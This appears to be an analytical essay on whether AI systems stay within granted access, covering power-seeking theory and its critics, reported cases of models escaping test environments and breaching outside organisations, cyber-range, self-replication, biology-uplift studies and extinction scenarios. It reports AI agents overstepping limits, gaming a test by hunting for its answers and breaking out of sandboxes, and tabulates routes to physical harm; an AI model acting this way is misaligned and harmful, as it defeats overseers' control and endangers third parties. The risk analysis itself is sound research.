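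The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the four outcomes in the small case have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, six put the 4 on A and 18 put it on B, C or D. Swapping the values of A and B turns any order that makes the left path best into one that makes the right path best, so the left path is best in at most half of the orders. Turner and colleagues prove the same for much larger environments and for any starting set of rewards, so they don't have to assume independent draws. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most sets of rewards make it optimal to stay alive, though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

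The theorem holds only under some demanding assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complex environments.
- The options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow the other, with only the labels changed.
- For the main result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and shutdown is a state it can never leave.
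- "Most" sets of rewards means most rearrangements, each counted equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They expect their main conclusions to extend to less idealised systems but leave that to later work.

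### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards choices that leave more options later and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

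The 3/4 result is compatible with this. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. It will probably wait on the first day, because today's prize is unlikely to beat every later one. But he shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while each round of Russian roulette the agent survives brings another choice. An agent with random desires is then more likely to start with Russian roulette than to take the safe option.

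Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources. An agent will likewise seek extra access only if the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks of trying to get it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

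The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that people who predict catastrophe need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. They must show that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

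He has a more technical objection to Turner's theorem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. By the same counting argument, most sets of rewards would favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If this worked, the danger would be easy to remove. If it didn't, because a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. The small case has the same weakness, since dividing outcome A into 97 trivially different versions, each with its own random value, would cut the chance that the right path is best from 3/4 to 3/100.

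Swapping rewards is also a poor guide to how a particular agent came to have its goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals much more likely than others.

Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions too well to take a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to tool use. The test is also easy, and a model that passes it could still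 use a password that nobody had given it.

Turner now doubts that his theorems apply to trained systems. He has written that he was wrong to defend reasoning about optimal policies, though he still finds the theorems interesting for systems that plan using their own internal measure of value. His essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) disputes the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will try to maximise them. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust a model's weights, and the resulting model may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular. One reader objected that developers design these algorithms to increase reward, so the algorithms' imperfections are no reason to expect a safe result.

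Turner's essay excludes systems that developers train to be agentic and autonomous. This is a large exception in 2026, because companies train coding agents on graded tasks that take many steps.

These criticisms seriously weaken the argument that a superintelligent system would seek control of the world by default. They do much less to support the middle reading, which is false if a system obtains even a modest amount of access that nobody chose to give it. To do that, a system needs only a task that extra access would help with, enough skill to get that access, and no tendency to hold back that is strong enough to stop it. Researchers can find out whether existing systems meet these conditions by observing them.

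### Using granted access for something else

Some systems exceed their authority without gaining any new access, as OpenAI's shopping agent, Replit's coding agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Those cases give little idea of how common the behaviour is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because several actions in one run may have the same cause. Neither figure shows how serious the actions were.

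None of this counts against the middle reading, because somebody chose to provide the access.

### Gaining access that people had withheld

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest counterexample to the middle reading. According to OpenAI's preliminary account (OpenAI, 2026), it was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. The test environment was isolated, with network access only for installing software packages, but the models reached the open internet and then Hugging Face's production database. They also got into four accounts on four other online services, two of which played a part in the intrusion.

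OpenAI had chosen to give its models a way to install software and Hugging Face had given them nothing, so neither company had chosen to give the models the access they ended up with. That access was within their reachable capability, but OpenAI learned this only after the models had used it.

The incident is also a good example of an instrumental subgoal. According to OpenAI, the models used substantial computing power to get internet access, worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in an independent investigation in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. On either account, internet access was only a means to another goal.

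Neither explanation involves self-preservation or a general pursuit of resources, so the incident is much better evidence for the modest version of instrumental convergence than for the catastrophic one. But it counts against Thorstad's optimism about language models. In a paper published in June 2026, a month before the break-in, he argued that the well-known examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal relied heavily on very simple systems. One was an agent that had learned in training to value keys and went on collecting them instead of opening the chests they fitted. The models that broke into Hugging Face were among the most capable in existence, and their broad knowledge of human affairs did not stop them from taking a narrow goal much too far.

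Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), test environments that Anthropic supplied had faulty settings, and Claude models reached the systems of three real organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The tests went back to April.

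This case is less clear-cut because a configuration mistake helped to create the opportunity. Anthropic arguably gave its models the wider access by accident. But the middle reading concerns access that someone *chose* to give, and neither Anthropic nor the three organisations chose to give this access.

Simulations can measure how often an AI system gains access nobody gave it, whereas real incidents, which come to light one at a time, show only that it is possible. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the Institute supplied a fully simulated environment with a limited set of permitted targets, and that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside that set in 29.2% of runs, compared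 with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but that doesn't show it was four times as inclined to exceed its instructions. A run counts only if the model completes the attack, so the rate depends on skill as well as inclination. Both models could have started such attacks equally often, with Astra finishing more of them. Comparing the number of attempts would separate the two explanations. The distinction matters less for the middle reading, because Astra obtained forbidden access more often under either explanation.

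### Could a system copy itself onto other computers?

If an AI system gains access to one outside computer, the people who run the system can still cut the connection or switch the system off. But if it could copy itself onto computers nobody had given it access to, and keep those copies running, switching off the original would no longer be enough to stop it.

Researchers test the skills needed for this separately. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of self-replication tests, covers obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. Some tests involve buying computer time from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer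 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This is a large improvement in a little over two years, but the tests are simplified versions of the real tasks. In practice, a system would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. With four stages and an independent 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), even if nobody tried to stop it. The leading models were also better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and maintaining access to the new machines.

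The UK AI Security Institute therefore judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself unprompted. Both findings are based on models released up to October 2025. Models have since become much better at attacking software, which would help with some of the steps in replication. The results are therefore a poor guide to what models in late 2026 could do, but they are still good evidence that the component skills can improve quickly.

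### Do security tests count as evidence?

The strongest objection is that most of this evidence comes from security tests, in which people asked for attacks and removed the restraints. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it prompted them to look for advanced exploits and switched off the filters that protect its public products. It had also made the models less likely to refuse such requests. The Institute tested Astra without its filters, and the breaches Anthropic disclosed also happened during cybersecurity tests.

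This reply is persuasive about how often such attacks happen. A customer who uses an ordinary product to summarise documents should not expect it to attack outside systems in anything close to 29.2% of tasks. The models in the tests had instructions that made attacks relevant, and fewer safeguards against them. OpenAI also said in late July that its review had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

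The reply is much weaker as a defence of the middle reading. OpenAI asked its models to attack the targets in the test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Permission to attack those targets didn't extend to other systems, so a model that broke into another company would still have gained access that nobody gave it.

Reducing a model's refusals doesn't supply access either, because refusals affect what a system tends to do, and the middle reading concerns what it can do. A filter that blocks an attack does limit what a system can do with its tools. But the barriers that mattered most here were the test environment's isolation and Hugging Face's own defences, and both were meant to be working. OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated. An ordinary office computer is usually much less isolated and so easier to escape from, though the models were more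 likely to attempt an escape in the test.

The objector can also point out that people stopped the break-in. Hugging Face's security team detected and contained it, OpenAI's team separately noticed the unusual activity, and OpenAI then deactivated the research prototype. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known precautions would have prevented the break-in. These points support a conditional version of the middle reading, in which a system stays within the access people give it as long as the barriers work and someone is monitoring it. They do not support the original version, in which the limit is inherent to the machine.

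Someone could defend the original wording by stretching "give" to cover everything the models could reach through faults in the connection they had. The middle reading would then be true but no longer reassuring, as with the browser that led to a calculator, because nobody knows every fault in their own software.

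## How far does digital access carry towards large-scale harm?

The models that broke into Hugging Face got as far as a database. To kill people or wreck a power station, someone or something has to act physically, and software by itself supplies no chemicals, equipment or hands-on skill. The objection is strongest here. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), warnings about AI rarely include a concrete, step-by-step account of how AI systems could get from their current abilities to threatening humanity.

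In most of the feared cases, an AI system would either take over machinery that already runs on software, such as pumps, turbines or factory robots, or make something new and dangerous, such as a disease-causing microbe or virus, with the help of people or robots.

| Route | Step | What a system could use |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Get into the owner's network | Software faults, weak passwords |
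| Machinery | Reach the computers that control the machines | Links that staff use to run the plant |
| Machinery | Choose commands that do damage | Engineering knowledge |
| Machinery | Get past safety devices and staff | Gaps in those defences, if there are any |
| Pathogen | Work out a method | Published science |
| Pathogen | Obtain materials and equipment | Suppliers and laboratories that serve researchers |
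| Pathogen | Do the laboratory work | Trained people or laboratory robots |
| Pathogen | Spread it faster than people can respond | Ordinary travel and contact |

Nothing in the last column was made to cause harm, so neither route requires anyone to build a weapon into an AI system. But a system might fail to obtain these things or use them effectively, and a single failure can stop the attempt. The objection therefore depends on how hard the steps are.

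### Getting into a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the first step on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used as practice targets. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with network access on both ranges.

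No model had finished either attack before April 2026, when AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table adds AISI's results from May, published in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Company network | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|
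| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

These samples are small, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 a little earlier. The clearer change is that a model finished the industrial attack at all.

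Both ranges lacked defences that a careful company would have. No staff were watching for intruders, no defensive software was running, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its office, management and research systems are separate, software on the machines looks for attacks, and the designers did not deliberately include a way in. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and had to take control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra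 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. If its true success rate were 75%, it would have had about a 3% chance of succeeding every time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models "built or repaired their own tools". They started on a machine running Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with programs for penetration testing. A defender of the strong reading could point to those programs, but leaving them out might only have slowed the models down.

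The result has other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. It had also turned off one of Windows' own protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could therefore skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete. The range still had no security team. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. That would give an alert team plenty of time to notice the attack and cut the connection, but it would not hinder an attack on a firm that leaves its network unmonitored over the weekend.

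In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The first step is therefore no longer much of a barrier on a poorly defended network, but the evidence on well-defended networks is still incomplete.

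### From the network to the machinery

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that in the early failures on Cooling Tower, both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the control system. Because they never reached the control system, these failures don't show whether the models could handle industrial equipment.

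Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, has since tested leading models on real equipment. It built an isolated imitation of a factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its staff told the models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no engineering documents. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

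The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own command languages. One model found that a program for supervising the plant already had open, logged-in connections to 14 devices. The model worked out that it could send the devices real commands while showing the operators false readings. The plant's designers had provided those connections so that staff could run it, much as Knight Capital had connected its router to the exchanges in order to trade.

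The models had to stop for human approval before anything physical happened and, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), before exploiting any vulnerability. Some defences also worked, including a setting that reserved control of a motor for someone at the machine, which blocked a remote start in one run. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the main finding agrees with AISI's later success with Cooling Tower.

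An attacker who can move a robotic arm still has to know how the plant works to do serious damage with it, because most wrong commands merely stop production or trip a safety device. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this knowledge is what would-be saboteurs mostly lack. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly 40 incidents for the second quarter of 2026, and very few reached the machinery. One attacker destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, apparently because he understood refrigeration. The programmers of a sabotage tool aimed at Israeli water plants never finished the part meant to do the damage, and a mistake in their code made the tool delete itself.

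Language models have learned from a lot of engineering text, so they might supply some of this knowledge. Early in 2026, an attacker using Claude broke into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, looking for data to steal. Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment as an important target. When told to attack the gateway, Claude tried to guess passwords and failed because the utility had chosen decent ones. The security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got past the gateway. Claude had supplied the first piece of industrial knowledge, recognising what matters, but the attack gives no evidence that it could have sabotaged the plant.

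Written attack plans are weak evidence that a model could cause large-scale harm. The security company Frenos tested 10 models on planning attacks against water and power systems, and judged the plans from three leading commercial models workable in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Nobody tested the plans on a real plant, where either mistake could have made the attack fail.

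A successful attack on one plant usually causes only local harm. To hurt people on a large scale, an AI system would have to hit a facility that very many people depend on, or repeat the attack at many plants with different equipment. Unlike human specialists, copies of a model can work on many plants at once. But other operators would learn of the first failures and could disconnect their equipment and, where possible, run it by hand.

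### Skilled hands in the laboratory

Biology is a better test of the objection, because growing a virus requires physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the subject. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

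The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

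Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A gap of one person is not evidence that the models made things worse. It is also not good evidence that they made no difference, because the confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have caused a large drop in the success rate or a substantial rise.

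The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a rare outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than they or their advisers expected. They calculated that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit is probably modest and unlikely to be very large. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it is less reliable because the researchers chose it after seeing how many people had finished. People with language models also got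 further on average, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

The benefit was small partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily recognise the errors. The models did give useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of their users succeeded at that task, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone handle a pipette or inspect a dish of cells may teach things that are hard to put into text.

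The trial appears to support the premise that the need for physical know-how limits what digital help can do. That limit isn't absolute, because five beginners completed the core tasks with only a web browser and a good laboratory. But they didn't have to build the laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the tasks into a single project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. A real attempt would be considerably harder. The trial also can't show how much protection controls on materials provide, because the beginners were given the materials.

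Participants also did most of their work with models older than GPT-5, which they had only for about the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures are not an estimate of the worst case, because models, users' skills and the available tools will all improve. A null result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about models released more than a year later. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a high score on a written biology test will translate directly into success in the lab.

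AISI's findings point to a larger benefit, though they mostly measure something different. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models with experts on troubleshooting questions about failed experiments. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%. By mid-2025, models had also begun to outperform experts on questions with photographs of laboratory work. That ability is useful to a beginner, but 40% of the people given language models in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded a picture.

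In another AISI study, non-experts wrote step-by-step instructions for recovering a virus. The odds that their instructions would be feasible were 4.7 times as high with a leading model as with the internet alone, and the interval of 2.8 to 7.9 excludes a small effect. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions, for example, the equivalent success rate with the model would be about 54%. The study shows an improvement in planning, the first step on the pathogen route, but people can write good instructions and still carry them out badly.

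The UK AI Security Institute also reports from internal studies that beginners with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the model helped. More determined people may also have used the model more, which could explain why heavier users succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between use and success in the cell-growing task.

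AISI found that models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to join them into a complete design in the right order, much as the models in the trial struggled with the assembly task. This weakness is digital, so better models could overcome it without any change in the physical world, although the work would still require manual skill.

### Could robots supply the hands?

An automated laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments that software specifies. If an AI system could send instructions to one, it might no longer need a trained person for much of the work. Doing the work would then depend partly on having access to the laboratory, as sending mail depends on having access to an account. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not apply to systems connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

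The evidence on this point is much thinner than on computer attacks. AISI expects "science agents", AI systems with added software for research, to speed up the design and execution of experiments. In recent demonstrations cited by Hong and colleagues, AI systems worked with trained researchers, who could spot and correct bad suggestions. These results are weak evidence of what a system could do with a robot and no scientist. A robot also handles only the materials and equipment it has, so somebody must order the supplies, load them and repair what breaks. The laboratory's owner could also inspect the requests, though a dangerous experiment may be hard to recognise from a few of its steps.

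General-purpose robots would further reduce an AI system's dependence on people. A RAND working paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities across most kinds of intellectual work) controlled robots that move easily and handle objects well. It concludes that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks in many settings, but that combining them with artificial general intelligence could create serious weaknesses across whole systems. The paper warns about a possible future, while Booz Allen's test provides more direct evidence for a smaller claim, that a model can take over a robot installed for ordinary factory work. That robot was a single laboratory arm that could not have kept a factory supplied or repaired itself.

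### What extinction would require

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use each of three existing dangers to kill everyone, without asking whether it would try.

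Their first scenario was nuclear war. If an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the catastrophe would be worse than any in history, but the team thought some people would probably survive. Humans are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

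The second scenario was a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team still judged the scenario plausible because it thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves as soon as they learned of the danger, because an AI would have to find and kill those people by other means.

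In the third scenario, an AI changed the climate with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas people could escape ordinary global warming by moving as far as the poles. To produce that much gas, an AI would have to direct a huge industrial effort without international monitors stopping it.

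Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

RAND concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. An objective is not a tool. People have already built the physical systems in the second item for their own purposes, though nuclear weapons were built for destruction. Persuasion needs only a way to communicate. The last item, the ability to keep running without people, is the hardest to obtain by taking over what exists, because power stations, chip factories and repairs all depend on people today. An AI would need robots and supply chains that nobody has yet built, although a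 company could build them for ordinary commercial reasons.

The Sociable summarises the study as saying that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority. This makes RAND sound closer to the original objection than it is. Vermeer thinks someone might plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". He also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. These statements are compatible because a company might build such an AI without intending to, but the AI would still have to pursue extinction deliberately and persistently.

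The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on extinction risks, disputes RAND's emphasis on the final survivors. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had already taken control of humanity would not need to hurry. It could make some people kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it could hunt down isolated communities over centuries. This is a good answer to the claim that remote islands would save the species, but it starts after people have lost control, and that loss of control is what most needs explaining. RAND's third and fourth requirements concern how an AI that still depends on human power stations and soldiers would keep people's cooperation for a very long time.

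### Damage so far and damage feared

Attackers have already caused physical damage through ordinary access to computer networks. In the six months to October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

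Known attacks involving AI have mostly hit data and online services. In late 2026 some services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after what Engadget calls an AI-powered hack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a model polishing a deceptive e-mail to a model running most of the attack, so readers can infer little from such labels about how much of the damage depended on AI. Investigators may also miss AI's role in an attack or choose not to disclose it.

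This damage is serious for the people affected but far below what the strongest warnings predict, partly because the most capable models are so new. Models that could complete even AISI's weakly defended company network appeared only in April 2026, and Anthropic at first restricted the leading one to selected partners. A few months without a disaster is little evidence about what happens when many people can use such models.

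An outage like the British one could reach the middle of Stix and colleagues' scale if it lasted longer and also hit several hospitals or ports at once, and attackers already exploit the kinds of access this would take. Digital access would not be enough to cause a deadly pandemic, which would also require materials and laboratory work. No published test has shown an AI system obtaining those materials and completing that work by itself.

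## Who decides what an AI system can reach, and how well do limits work?

Several parties decide what an AI system can reach, and often none of them sees the whole system, so it is a mistake to treat "the designers" as one group, as the objection does. In the office assistant example, one company trains the model, and another may sell the agent software around it. The firm's owner installs the product and sets the payment limit. An employee then connects her own mailbox because it saves her time. She doesn't know what the model learned in training, and the company that trained it doesn't know she connected her mailbox.

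In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, controls much less of its Breeze agents. It uses OpenAI's models and gives business customers templates for describing the agent they want, so it can't foresee every use. The customer decides whether a person must approve the agent's actions, but can't inspect the model. Approval is the default, though an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues warn that when control is divided like this, no single company clearly bears responsibility.

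Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model and connect it to anything. The developer can't take the weights back or know what people will add to them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules aimed at models miss much of the capability that other people add after release by giving a model more computing time per answer, better tools or restricted data. In one of their examples, a method that uses more computing for each answer let Qwen3-4B, a small model with open weights, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers try to anticipate such gains before release, but they can't test every combination people might build.

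Website owners also have a say, at least in theory. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Agents that act for a user often ignore it, and six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent called Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant doing the same. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. In such a dispute, the user has chosen to give the agent access and the website's owner has objected, so the meaning of "the access someone chose to give" depends on whether the user's choice or the owner's counts.

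### What the connected tools let agents change

Most of these connections now follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. A programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support MCP.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 published tools from 19,388 of these servers and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that change something make up 36% of those published, but people download them far more than the rest. The next table shows how Stein's main figures changed.

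| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of downloads that goes to tools that change something | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads that goes to general-purpose tools, such as browser control | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Share of new servers with signs that an AI system helped to write them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

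A download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers, and he counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a server to read her calendar therefore also adds to the count for the tool that deletes appointments. This makes 65% a poor estimate of how often agents change things. It is a better estimate of how often people give agents the ability to change things, which is what matters here. People who install a server for one tool may not notice what else comes with it.

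Most of this access is far from catastrophic. Software and other computing work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Outside finance, Stein found few tools from established companies for high-stakes work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. However, the data don't include companies' private tools, which are probably how an agent would get access to a hospital's records or a factory's controls.

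The last row of the table complicates the idea that people supply the tools. Stein counted a server if its first month showed any trace of a coding agent, so many programmers may have had only a little help. A person also still had to publish the result. But an agent with a command line can write a program for its own use, as the models did when they built or repaired tools in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test. If agents routinely make the tools they need, a list of published tools will no longer show what agents can do.

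Figures for how many firms use agents are less informative. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That could include companies where only one employee had tried one. The survey is also more than a year old and doesn't cover what the agents could reach.

### How much access does a developer give its own model?

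A company that trains a model knows more about its faults than any customer does, so the access it gives the model internally is a useful guide to how much caution limits access in practice. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026, the company's research, model training and security staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily, often as an agent that worked without frequent human contact and could use the company's computing resources. The only permission the company specifically mentions withholding is control over the settings that determine who can access what.

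The company examined six ways a model with that much access could cause later harm. For example, a model could plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and that limits on its tools and access could not by themselves rule out any of the six. It still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. That rating depends on evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt these actions and that the company's monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did.

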